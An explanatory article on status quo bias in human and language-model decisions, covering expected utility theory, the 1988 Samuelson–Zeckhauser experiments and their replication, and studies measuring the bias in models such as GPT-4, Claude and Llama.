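# Status quo bias in large language model decisions and what it means for expected utility theory

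## Expected utility theory and the idea of status quo bias

Status quo bias is the tendency to choose an option more often merely because it is already in place. It may partly explain why a company keeps its supplier, an employee keeps the same health plan, or a voter re-elects the incumbent. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people since the 1980s. More recently, researchers have put similar questions to large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with conflicting results.

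The results matter for expected utility theory, which neoclassical economists use to explain, predict and prescribe choices under risk, according to Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. The theory values an option only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, so being the current option does not in itself change an option's value.

### Expected utility

An option, in this theory, is a lottery: a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Every outcome x has a utility u(x), a number for how much the chooser values it. The expected utility of the option is the sum of those utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

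EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The rational choice is the option with the highest sum.

Suppose someone can choose between $40 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. If their utility equals the dollar amount, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so they should prefer it to the $40. Many people would still take the $40, and the theory allows for this because utility need not rise in proportion to money. If a more cautious person's utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the $40 has a utility of about 6.3, while the toss has an expected utility of only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The first person maximises expected utility by taking the toss, and the second does so by taking the $40. Choosing an option with a lower average payout is therefore not irrational by itself.

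In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can recover such utilities from a person's preferences, provided those preferences meet four conditions, now known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent. Someone with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo may find them equally good, but "I cannot compare them" breaks the axiom.
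- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles. Whoever prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse outcome there is always a gamble exactly as good as anything in the middle. For some chance of winning $100 (and otherwise nothing), the gamble is worth precisely $40 to the chooser.
- Independence: mixing the same third thing into two lotteries does not reverse their order. If you prefer a concert ticket to a football ticket, you also prefer "heads the concert, tails an umbrella" to "heads the football, tails an umbrella".

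By the representation theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the chooser ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The proof constructs this function by assigning the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the chooser is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For the cautious person above, with $0 as the worst outcome and $100 as the best, $40 has a utility of about 0.63. The scale is arbitrary, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, because adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change any choice.

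The theorem concerns only the pattern of choices, not the process behind them, so a person, a firm or a computer program that has never calculated a utility still counts as an expected utility maximiser if its choices fit the pattern. The formula also leaves open how to interpret the probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used objective chances, but many later theorists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, read the probabilities as degrees of belief. Several questions in this literature give no odds, so they require the second reading.

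### Frame invariance

The four axioms concern lotteries and do not mention wording, so two descriptions of the same lottery count as one lottery. Applying the theory to a questionnaire requires a further assumption that preferences do not depend on how the options are described. This assumption is called frame invariance, and textbooks often leave it unstated. If A and B stay the same, calling A "current" should not change the choice between them.

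Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) wrote in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* that, in the rational choice model, only features that matter to the chooser's preferences can influence the decision, so neither the order of the options nor any label on them should make a difference.

An employee picks pension fund A when a form lists A and B without comment, but picks B when the form describes B as the fund she already holds. Switching is free, and each fund is the same on both forms. Unless she is indifferent between the funds, no single ranking fits both choices. Her choices within each form may still satisfy transitivity and independence, but together they violate the assumption that she ranks the funds themselves rather than descriptions of them. Cases outside the laboratory are rarely this clear, because switching often takes money or effort, and calling an option "current" may hint that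 somebody once had a good reason to choose it. An experiment on status quo bias has to remove these reasons to stay with the current option, or at least keep them small.

### The 1988 experiments

William Samuelson of Boston University and Richard Zeckhauser of Harvard gave a questionnaire to 486 students, more than three-quarters of them first-year MBA students. They had 20 to 25 minutes to complete it in class and were not paid. In each question, the student played a decision maker who had to divide a road safety budget, invest an inheritance, bid for an army mattress contract, choose an academic job, expand a state's prisons or pick the colour of a new car.

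Every question came in several versions. Under neutral framing, the options had no labels. Under status quo framing, the text described one option as the current state of affairs (the status quo option) and the others as alternatives to it. In the neutral version of the investment question, for example, the student inherits a sum of money, while in the status quo version the student inherits a portfolio already invested in, say, a moderate-risk company, and the text adds that taxes and commissions on any change are insignificant. Across versions, each option was the status quo at some point, and the number of options varied from two to four. No student saw two versions of the same question, so all comparisons are between groups.

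These are some of the results from the questions with four options. The figures are the shares of students who chose the option.

| Option | As the status quo | Neutral framing | With another option as the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid $115,000 for the mattress contract | 76% | 58% | 45% |
| Invest in municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Take the red car | 53% | 22% | 15% |
| Choose the East Coast teaching job | 65% | 52% | 29% |
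| House 2,000 prisoners in a densely settled area | 34% | 27% | 33% |

The order seen in the first four rows (highest as the status quo, lower under neutral framing, lowest with a rival as the status quo) held for 46 of the 66 options in the whole set. The groups were small, often 20 to 50 students, and many single comparisons were weak: 31 of 54 reached significance at the lenient 10% level. To get an overall figure Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all the questions and fitted a straight line:

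SQ = 0.17 + 0.83 × NEUT

The regression can also be written as SQ = NEUT + 0.17 × (1 − NEUT), where NEUT is an option's share under neutral framing and SQ is its share as the status quo. It is as if the status quo label moved about one in six of the people who would otherwise have picked something else. An option that half the students would choose anyway rises to about 59%, one that a tenth would choose rises to about 25%, and one that 80% would choose gains only about three points. The two economists called the regression "rough-and-ready", and it averages over very different questions, so it should not be treated as a constant of human nature.

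A weakness of the design is that the status quo option always came first in the list. The researchers shuffled the other options, and all options under neutral framing, and found no effect of position. This is some evidence, though indirect, that putting the status quo option first did not affect the results.

Two further questions measured the effect of the status quo on a continuous scale. In one, students acted as a water commissioner and divided a reservoir between a town and its farmers after reading what the previous commissioner had done in the last drought. When he had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, students gave it 153,000 on average; when he had given it 300,000, they gave it 200,000. Adding 200,000 acre-feet to the previous allocation raised the average answer by roughly 50,000. In the other question, students ran a consulting firm and named the rent at which they would just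 be willing to move office, with the new landlord paying for the move. Those in the older building would pay an average premium of about 10% of the higher rent to move to the newer one. Those already in the newer building wanted a rent cut of about 22% to leave it.

In all of these questions the experimenters set the status quo, but in a second part of the questionnaire the students created it themselves. They leased aircraft for a small airline for one year, then chose again for the next year under a changed economic forecast, with no charge for changing the lease. In the simplest version about 80% kept their fleet. But a student may prefer the same fleet in good times and bad, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser say that such inertia is not itself evidence of bias. The proper test compares students who face a given forecast in their first year with students who face the same forecast after a year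 of the opposite one. In the version the researchers designed to be cleanest, 87% leased a large fleet when good conditions came first, compared with 66% when good conditions followed bad.

But only two of the four versions of the airline task gave significant effects. In a third, the differences were small but in the expected direction, and in the fourth they were in the opposite direction. The researchers attributed this to an option that combined a large fleet with more advertising, which students liked whatever the conditions. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because one of the two successful versions also offered that option, though only in the second year. The evidence that people are attached to their own earlier choices is therefore weaker than the evidence that wording affects their decisions.

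The same article also examines two sets of real decisions, about health plans and retirement funds. At Harvard in 1986, the long-established Blue Cross health plan covered 27% of employees aged 21 to 31 who had enrolled years before, but only 6% of new enrollees of the same age. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 50% and 25%. Fewer than 4% of employees changed plan in an ordinary year. New enrollees serve as the neutral group, but long-standing members also risked losing their doctors if they switched. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that let members keep their doctors, hundreds moved to it. For retirement funds, the gap between new and old participants was mostly small.

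### The 2021 replication

More than thirty years after the 1988 study, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) published *Revisiting the status quo bias*, which they believed was the first preregistered direct replication, meaning that they filed their analysis plan before collecting data. They estimated that the original tests had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported. They recruited two samples of 311 and 316 Americans online, a year apart, and used four of the original questions, always with four options. Participants had to answer comprehension questions, including one about what the status quo was, before they saw the options. This guards against careless reading, but it may also have drawn more attention to the status quo label than the original wording did.

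The road safety budget gave the strongest result. In both samples, every split of the money was significantly more popular as the status quo than as an alternative to it. The smallest difference was 0.44 in Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions (about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). The researchers judged that the academic job and investment questions also replicated, with effects of 0.27 to 0.75 for the job and 0.16 to 0.47 for the investment. They based this on the general direction of the results, since many of the individual comparisons were not significant.

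The car colour question did not replicate. Every colour gained from being the status quo in 1988, but none did so consistently across the two samples in 2021. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people know which colours they like, and that a car the dealer offered two days ago is hardly a status quo. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. The airline task was not among the four questions, so the weaker half of the 1988 evidence still lacks a replication from this team.

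### A different choice and a worse choice

Writers on status quo bias often conflate the claim that people choose the current option more often because of its label with the claim that they choose it although a better one is available. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a West German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Offered scores of modern plans, the townspeople picked one very like their old, winding layout. The story suggests attachment to the familiar, but nobody showed that another plan would have served the townspeople better by their own standards.

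If random groups read the same options under neutral and status quo framing and their choices differ, the status quo label caused the difference. This comparison cannot show that anyone chose badly. There is no correct way to split a budget between safer cars and safer highways, and a student who keeps the present split may have chosen the better one. The label may also sway only people who were nearly indifferent, and they lose almost nothing from choosing differently.

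To show a worse choice, an experimenter needs a yardstick such as money or points, and the mattress contract comes close to having one. Fulfilling the contract costs $100,000, and the chance of winning falls as the bid rises:

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit | Expected utility if u is the square root of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $115,000 | 70% | $10,500 | 85.7 |
| $120,000 | 60% | $12,000 | 84.9 |
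| $125,000 | 50% | $12,500 | 79.1 |
| $130,000 | 40% | $12,000 | 69.3 |

The $115,000 bid has the lowest expected profit of the four, but it was the most popular. When it was labelled the status quo, 76% of students chose it, but 58% also chose it under neutral framing, so most of its popularity did not come from the label. It is also the best bid for someone as cautious as the person who took the sure $40. That is a lot of caution for a company bidding on one contract, but expected utility theory permits it.

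The students' choices on the investment question are harder to justify. The moderate-risk company has an expected return of 0.5 × 30% − 0.3 × 20% = 9%, and Treasury securities offer the same 9% almost without risk. Leaving taxes aside, an investor who dislikes risk should prefer the Treasuries, and one who enjoys it should prefer the high-risk company, which has an expected return of 28%. The moderate-risk company therefore looks like a poor choice under almost any stable attitude to risk, yet 9 of 28 students chose it under neutral framing, more than chose either the Treasuries or the high-risk company. When it was labeled the status quo, 7 of 18 chose it.

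A test with known payoffs but no neutral version would have made all of the error look like status quo bias. To show that the status quo label itself leads people or language models into worse choices, an experiment needs payoffs that settle which option is better and a version of the same question without the label.

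## The road safety budget choice given to five models

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 the road safety budget choice from the 1988 questions. The model favoured whichever budget the prompt described as the current one. A revised version of the paper from February 2026, written with Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning, repeats the test on five newer models. All five leaned toward the current budget, although the size of the effect varied a lot.

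Horton's paper is mainly about using language models to study people. The models stand in for human subjects, so an economist can try out an experiment for a few dollars before paying anyone to take part. Horton calls these stand-ins *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Copying a human bias makes a model useful for this purpose, even if the same bias would be a fault in a model that gives advice.

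### The question

In the prompt, the National Highway Safety Commission has to divide its budget between two research programmes. One aims to make cars safer (bumpers, bodies, gas tanks, seatbelts) and the other to make interstate highways safer (guard rails, grading, interchanges, lower speed limits in selected places). The four options give cars 70%, 60%, 50% or 30% of the budget, and highways the rest.

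Under neutral framing, the question lists the four splits. Under status quo framing, it adds a sentence giving the commission's present split and rewrites the options as changes from that split. In the wording that Xiao and colleagues gave to people, the first option for a commission now at 70–30 is "Maintain present budget amounts for the programs." The others decrease the car programme by 10%, 20% or 40% and raise the highway programme "by like amount". The table shows the options for each possible present split, as changes to the car programme in percentage points of the total budget.

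| Resulting split (cars–highways) | Present split 70–30 | Present split 60–40 | Present split 50–50 | Present split 30–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | Maintain | Raise by 10 | Raise by 20 | Raise by 40 |
| 60–40 | Decrease by 10 | Maintain | Raise by 10 | Raise by 30 |
| 50–50 | Decrease by 20 | Decrease by 10 | Maintain | Raise by 20 |
| 30–70 | Decrease by 40 | Decrease by 30 | Decrease by 20 | Maintain |

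The wording is flawed because cutting a programme by 10% when it receives 70% of the budget leaves it with 63%, not 60%. Taken literally, the wording makes the three alternatives to a 70–30 budget 63–37, 56–44 and 42–58. Most people probably read the percentages as shares of the whole budget, as the researchers intended, but anyone who reads them literally does not face the same four options under both framings.

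In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's study, 128 students answered a four-option version of this question that included a current budget, and 57 of them (45%) kept that budget. Judging by the answers of students who saw neutral framing, about 23% would have chosen it if the status quo had made no difference. The effect was larger for the 70–30 split, which rose from 18% under neutral framing to 52% as the status quo, than for the 50–50 split, which rose from 21% to 32%.

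### Personas and repeated choices

A language model asked the same question repeatedly tends to give the same answer. In another experiment in the 2023 draft, about dividing money between two people, Horton found that the models did not show the variation seen among human subjects unless he gave the models different preferences. He therefore used persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a person with stated traits or beliefs.

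For the budget question in 2023, he created 100 personas by adding "Your own beliefs are:" to the prompt, followed by a randomly chosen view. Each persona answered five times, once under neutral framing and once with each split as the status quo, which gave 500 answers in total. Under neutral framing, the GPT-3 model (text-davinci-003) most often chose 50–50 and never chose 60–40. Yet every split, including 60–40, became the most common answer when it was the status quo.

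The 2026 version is larger and has a slightly different design. The researchers wrote twelve statements of belief and used each one with and without saying that the person owns a car, for a total of 24 personas. Every persona faced four framings, one for each possible present budget. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 from Anthropic, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and the others followed in 2024 and 2025, so all five are old by the standards of late 2026. The five models made 6,999 choices in total, an average of between 14 and 15 for each combination of persona, framing and model.

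The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 1. At this setting, the model draws each answer in proportion to its probability, so repeating a prompt shows how likely the model is to choose each budget. At temperature 0, the model always gives its most probable answer. If the status quo raised the chance of choosing 50–50 from 55% to 90%, a test at temperature 0 would show no change, because 50–50 would be the most probable answer in both cases.

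Researchers cannot easily give one person all four framings. A student who reads the budget question four times, with a different present budget each time, will soon guess what the experiment is about and may repeat the first answer to look consistent. The 1988 study compared groups instead, so it could not show whether a particular student would have switched. A model receives each prompt as a separate request, and nothing carries over from one to the next, so the same persona can answer under every framing without pressure to be consistent.

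This makes for a clean comparison, but the 6,999 choices are not independent, because they come from five models and 24 personas. Asking GPT-4 the same questions another thousand times would measure its tendencies more precisely but would add nothing about other models or other decisions.

### The conditional logit model

Horton and his co-authors estimated the effect with a conditional logit model, a standard statistical tool for choices among several options. It assumes that each option has a score and that options with higher scores are more likely to be chosen.

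Let S be 1 for the current budget and 0 for the other three. The score of an option is then

V = β × S + terms for the option's other features

The number β, the status quo coefficient, is how much an option's score rises when it becomes the current one. To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total for all four options:

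P(option) = e^V(option) ÷ (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + e^V₃ + e^V₄)

The computer then searches for the value of β that makes the observed choices most probable. Expected utility theory together with frame invariance predicts a β of 0, meaning that the label has no effect. A positive β means the label shifts choices toward the current budget, and a negative β means it shifts them toward change.

GPT-4's coefficient was 0.931. Suppose the four budgets are equally attractive apart from the label. Each of the three alternatives has a score of 0, and e⁰ is 1. The current budget has a score of 0.931, and e^0.931 is about 2.54. Its probability is therefore 2.54 ÷ (2.54 + 1 + 1 + 1), or about 46%, while each alternative falls from 25% to about 18%. The same calculation for the other models gives these results:

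| Model | Status quo coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance of keeping the current budget if all four are otherwise equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.931 | 2.54 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 0.316 | 1.37 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.911 | 2.49 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.703 | 2.02 | 40% |
| DeepSeek | 0.762 | 2.14 | 42% |

The percentages for four of the models are close to the 45% of students who kept the current budget in 1988, and GPT-4o's is well below it. The comparison is rough because the models' percentages were calculated for four equally attractive budgets, and the models, unlike the students, were playing assigned personas.

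The effect also depends on how attractive the option already is. With GPT-4's coefficient, an option that has a 50% chance without the label rises to about 72%, but one with a 1% chance rises only to about 2.5%. A persona that strongly favours highways will seldom switch to a car-heavy budget just because it is the current one. GPT-4o's low coefficient could therefore mean that the label influences it less, or that it follows its persona more strictly, so the label changes fewer of its choices, and the coefficient alone cannot show which explanation is right.

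In both pairs of models from the same company, the newer one had the smaller coefficient. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, especially since the drop from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 was modest.

The basic version of the model treats all three alternatives to the current budget alike. If 70–30 is the current split, 60–40 and 30–70 both have S = 0, although 60–40 is a small adjustment and 30–70 reverses the commission's priorities. The basic version also assumes that labeling an option the status quo reduces the votes for each alternative in proportion to its popularity. Neither assumption suits options that lie along a line. Someone who would like to spend less on cars but feels drawn to the present budget may compromise on 60–40, and the basic version counts this as a rejection of the status quo.

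It therefore makes sense to look at distance as well, and one specification in the 2026 paper uses the distance between each option and the current budget. With a current budget of 70–30, 60–40 is 10 points away and 30–70 is 40 points away. If only the label matters, nearby options should do no better than distant ones after accounting for their other features. If the current budget works as an anchor, nearby options should also gain. The students' answers to the 1988 water question fit the second pattern.

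The analysis also includes the share of money that each option gives to car safety. The paper's comment on this term appears to contradict the signs in its table, so the term is not a reliable basis for conclusions about which programme the models preferred.

### Other explanations for the effect

The 2026 test has no neutral framing, so the models never answered the question without a current budget in it. The test can still detect an effect of the status quo, because each split appears both as the current budget and as an alternative, with the same persona prompts. But it lacks the comparison with neutral framing, which Xiao and colleagues call the stricter test of status quo bias. Without that comparison, the test can't show whether the label makes the current budget more attractive or whether describing the others as changes makes them less attractive. It also means that the 25% starting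 point in the worked example is an assumption. The 2023 experiment did include neutral framing, but only for a single GPT-3 model.

The wording raises a related problem, because when a split becomes the status quo, its description changes from something like "decrease the car programme" to "maintain" the present amounts. A model might avoid the word "decrease" because cutting a safety programme sounds bad, whatever the programme receives now. That would be a framing effect that violates frame invariance, but it would be caused by the mention of a cut rather than by a budget being current. A cleaner prompt would state the present budget in the introduction and then list the four splits in the same words every time, which would also remove the ambiguity about percentages.

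The order of the options could matter too, because some language models favour an answer for its position. In the 2023 experiment on dividing money, the weaker GPT-3 models almost always chose "Left", the option listed first, whatever preferences the prompt gave them, and Horton could not rule out that the order was responsible. If "maintain" always comes first, a preference for the first option can't be distinguished from status quo bias. The current budget always came first in the 1988 questionnaire, whereas Xiao and colleagues shuffled the options.

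A model may also have sensible reasons to keep the current budget, such as avoiding disruption to research already under way. The wording given to people does not rule out such switching costs. When seminar audiences raised this issue, Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested alternative wordings that played switching costs down, and the answers did not change significantly. But they did this only for the investment, mattress, car and airline questions, not for the road safety budget question that the models answered.

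The experiment attaches no payoff to any split, so it could not show that the models chose badly, even if the label alone caused the whole effect. A coefficient of 0.931 measures only how often the answer changes.

The personas make it even harder to draw conclusions about the models themselves. A model told to answer as a car owner who cares about highway safety might give its own recommendation, or it might predict what such a person would choose. If people favour the status quo, an accurate prediction will too, so even an expected utility maximiser would give biased answers when asked to predict their behaviour. This is the intended result for Horton, who wants to simulate people, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence of whether GPT-4 would favour the current budget when asked for its own advice. A version without personas would be a better test of that.

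### Memorisation

All five models were probably trained on text that included the budget question. The 1988 article had more than 5,000 citations by the time of the 2021 replication, and Xiao and colleagues then put their full materials online. A model could recognise the question, connect it with status quo bias and give the answer that matches the literature. The experiment would then measure what the model learned about people from its training data rather than how it makes decisions.

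Among other replies to this objection, Horton and his co-authors point out that models invent facts, which would be odd if they only repeated their training data, and that the models' answers in the paper often differ from those of the human subjects in the original studies. This is good evidence against exact copying, but much weaker evidence against a general lean in the expected direction, which would be enough to produce a positive coefficient.

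They also argue that memorisation is harmful only when it is shallow, as when a student memorises the answer to one game theory problem and fails when the numbers change. A student who has memorised the general rule can solve new problems. Similarly, a model that has absorbed what social scientists know about human behaviour and applies it sensibly will simulate people better. This is a reasonable defence of simulation, but it doesn't establish whether the model itself is biased, because a model can know the general rule about human bias and apply it only when it plays a human.

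In the 2023 draft, Horton tested directly for memorization by asking GPT-3 what share of people had chosen "Left" in four games from a 2002 experiment by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. It answered 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, but the true figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%, so it clearly had not memorized the results. However, the check used a different experiment and a model older than the five in the 2026 test, and a model could reproduce the direction of status quo bias without having memorized exact figures.

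Rewording the prompt is a more useful check, as another experiment in the 2026 paper shows. The models judged whether a hardware store acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. The researchers repeated this at different temperatures, with a changed context, and with the prompt translated into other languages and back into English. In every version, the models judged larger price rises less fair. The effect of political personas was less stable. With the original wording, models given "liberal" personas rated the store's behaviour 0.73 points lower on a four-point scale than those given "moderate" ones. After translation, they rated it 0.12 points higher.

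The paper reports these checks only for the snow shovels, so it is unclear whether answers to the budget question are just as sensitive to wording. The only safeguard for the budget question is the public code, which lets anyone inspect the prompts and rerun them on newer models but doesn't stop a model from recognising a famous question.

A better test would keep the structure of the question and change everything else. For example, it could ask the models to divide a museum's budget between restoration and school visits, using percentages that appear in no published study. If the coefficients stayed about the same, recall of the 1988 question would be unlikely to explain them. If they changed, the direction would matter, because textbooks present status quo bias as a mistake, and a model that recognises the road safety question may just as well have learned to avoid the current budget as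 to favour it.

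## A test of twenty models that found a preference for change

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave twenty models 1,000 newly generated tests of status quo bias, so the models could not answer from memory of published questions. Eighteen of the models leaned away from the current option, whereas all five models in Horton's road safety test had leaned toward it.

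Researchers at the Technical University of Munich built the status quo tests as part of a larger benchmark. They started with a chart of 188 cognitive biases, ranked them by how many publications on management mentioned each one, and kept thirty that they could test in a language model. Status quo bias came twentieth, with 700 publications. They released the work as a preprint in October 2024 and published a revised version in 2025.

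### How GPT-4o wrote the tests

Each test starts from a pair of templates. A template is the text of a decision with gaps, each with an instruction about what may fill it. The anchoring template (anchoring is the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen) begins "Suppose you are", leaves gaps for the type of manager and the organisation, and then asks for a task in which this manager allocates a resource. The two templates in a pair are nearly identical but differ in the feature that should bring out the bias.

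To fill the gaps, the researchers first created realistic settings. They took 25 industry groups from a standard classification and had GPT-4o name eight common manager positions in each, then invent a decision for every position, which gave 200 scenarios. In one, a clinical operations manager at a pharmaceutical company has seen the early results of a drug trial and must decide whether to go on to the next phase. The researchers read all 200 and regenerated the scenarios for three industries where at least one was implausible.

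GPT-4o then filled in the templates five times for each scenario, which makes 200 × 5 = 1,000 tests per bias and 30,000 in total. When the same gap appears in both templates of a pair, the software fills it once and copies the text into the other template. The status quo test depends on this because the options must stay the same when the label moves.

It is safer to treat the 1,000 status quo tests as 200 decisions, because the five versions of each scenario share a manager, a company and a problem. The tests for some other biases also vary a number from one version to the next, but the description of the status quo test mentions no such number, so its versions probably differ only in GPT-4o's phrasing. Two hundred decisions still offer far more variety than a single question about road safety.

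The researchers checked only ten tests for each bias by hand, 300 in all, and found three with flaws that could affect the logic. They also checked automatically whether GPT-4o had followed the instructions for the gaps, but only for seven biases, which did not include status quo bias.

### Moving the status quo label

Malberg and colleagues describe the status quo template in words and do not print it. The prompt presents a decision with two options, one of them as the status quo and the other as an alternative. A second prompt presents the same two options with the roles exchanged. An invented example in this form would be:

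> You are a logistics manager at a food company and must decide how to deliver to shops. Option A, the status quo, is to use one national carrier. Option B, the alternative, is to use several regional carriers. Which option do you choose?

In the paired prompt, the regional carriers are the status quo and the national carrier is the alternative. The model answers both prompts on a seven-point scale. The paper doesn't print this scale, but it probably resembled the one printed for a similar two-option test, which runs from "Very likely opinion A" to "Very likely opinion B".

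A model may prefer regional carriers for good reasons, such as lower risk if one company fails. An experimenter using a single prompt could not separate that preference from an effect of the label. When the label is swapped, a model that simply prefers regional carriers gives the same answer both times, so only a change in the answer counts as an effect of the label.

The swap does not control for the order of the answers, so the researchers also reversed that order in a randomly chosen half of the tests. A model that always picked the first answer would score about zero on average, as would one that picked at random. As a check, the researchers ran a random chooser, which scored −0.03 on status quo bias.

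This is better control than in the 1988 questionnaire, but it covers only the list of answers. If the description of the decision always introduces the status quo first and the alternative second, as in the invented example, a model that favours whatever it read last would appear to favour change. It is unclear from the paper's account of the test whether the descriptions always followed this order.

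Each model answers in two steps. It first receives the decision with an instruction to select exactly one option, and it may reason at any length before choosing. In a separate call, the same model then receives only the list of options and its written answer, and must give the number of the option it chose. The temperature is 0 in both steps, so the test records only the model's most probable answer.

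Some models sometimes failed to give a usable choice. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the twenty, failed in 33% of all tests in the benchmark, so its scores are less reliable than those of the other models.

### The score

Let a₁ be the answer to the first prompt and a₂ the answer to the second. In its most common form, the score for a test is

m = k(a₁ − a₂) ÷ max(a₁, a₂)

The denominator is the larger of the two answers. The factor k is 1 or −1 and corrects for the direction of the scale. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a later study using part of the benchmark, explains that researchers set k for each test so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction the bias predicts for humans.

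In the example, 1 means "very likely A" and 7 means "very likely B". Status quo bias would produce a low answer when A is the status quo and a high answer when B is, so k has to be −1. Suppose a model answers 6 when A is the status quo and 2 when B is. It has chosen the alternative both times, and its score is −1 × (6 − 2) ÷ 6 = −0.67. Other pairs of answers give these scores:

| Answer when A is the status quo | Answer when B is the status quo | Score | Meaning |
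|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | +0.67 | Favours whichever option is current |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | Favours B under either label |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Favours neither option |
| 6 | 2 | −0.67 | Favours whichever option is the alternative |
| 1 | 2 | +0.50 | Favours A, slightly less when B is current |
| 6 | 7 | +0.14 | Favours B, slightly more when B is current |

The last two rows show why the size of a score is hard to interpret. In both, the label moves the answer one point toward the current option, but the score is three and a half times as large at the low end of the scale because the denominator is smaller. The formula does not favour change over the status quo, however, because exchanging the two answers only changes the sign of the score, and reversing the list in half the tests spreads the distortion over both options.

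With answers from 1 to 7, the formula can only give scores between −0.86 and 0.86, yet Gemma 2 9B averages −0.95 on another seven-point test in the benchmark. The researchers must have scored at least that test differently, perhaps by counting from 0 or by using the offsets in the fuller version of their formula. Neither would turn a preference for the status quo into a preference for change, but a score of −0.43 cannot be converted into points on the scale or a percentage of choices.

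An average of −0.43 could come from a mild preference for the alternative in every test, or from a strong preference for it in about half of the tests and no effect from the label in the rest.

### The scores

The twenty models came from eight developers, who released the tested versions between January and September 2024. These are their average scores on status quo bias:

| Developer | Models and scores | Release of versions tested |
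|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo −0.69, GPT-4o −0.43, GPT-4o mini −0.31 | January to August 2024 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B −0.61, Llama 3.1 405B −0.55, Llama 3.1 70B −0.53, Llama 3.2 1B −0.31, Llama 3.2 3B +0.24 | July to September 2024 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku −0.61 | March 2024 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.60, Gemini 1.5 Pro −0.59, Gemma 2 27B −0.48, Gemma 2 9B −0.45 | July to September 2024 |
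| Mistral AI | Mistral Small −0.60, Mistral Large −0.57 | July to September 2024 |
| Microsoft | WizardLM-2 7B −0.59, WizardLM-2 8x22B −0.39, Phi-3.5 +0.05 | April to September 2024 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B −0.26 | September 2024 |
| 01.AI | Yi-Large −0.57 | June 2024 |

The paper gives an average of −0.42, which appears to include the random chooser. Without it, the twenty models average −0.44. Both models with positive scores are small, with about three and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Small size alone does not explain their scores, because the eight-billion-parameter Llama scored −0.61.

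Most of the thirty biases had positive average scores, so the models usually erred in the same direction as people. Only status quo bias and the disposition effect had strongly negative averages. Malberg and colleagues interpret both negative scores as a preference for change. For status quo bias, this follows from the design of the test.

A general taste for change fits the result on the disposition effect less well. The disposition effect is the tendency of investors to sell assets that have risen in value and keep those that have fallen. In the test, the model chooses which of two assets it would rather sell, and a negative score means that it sells the one that has fallen. The model gives up one asset either way, so keeping the winner is no more of a change than keeping the loser, and the result is only weak support for a general taste for change.

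Horton's road safety test also included GPT-4o, whose status quo coefficient was positive, though the smallest of the five models. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the reversal suggests that some difference between the tests affects the results, and that differences between the models don't fully explain the conflict.

### Later uses of the dataset

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran the same tests on two older models, OLMo-7B from 2024 and T5-11B from 2020. They trained each model further on two collections of instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated every combination three times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. The last column gives the scores of the versions that the models' developers trained.

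| Model and instruction data | Status quo scores in three runs | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B with Tulu-2 | −0.53, −0.44, +0.27 | −0.04 |
| OLMo-7B with Flan | +0.02, +0.03, −0.02 | |
| T5-11B with Flan | −0.01, +0.05, +0.52 | +0.86 |
| T5-11B with Tulu-2 | +0.04, −0.04, −0.06 | |

Three runs of OLMo with Tulu-2 used the same training data, but one favoured the status quo and the other two favoured change. Status quo bias varied more between runs than any other bias the team measured in that model. A single score for a small model may therefore reflect random variation in training.

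Chance is a poor explanation for the original result, however. If each of the twenty models were equally likely to lean either way, eighteen or more would lean toward change only about once in 5,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme because models from the same developer are related and all the models learn from similar text. Even so, something in the test or shared by the models must have pushed them in the same direction.

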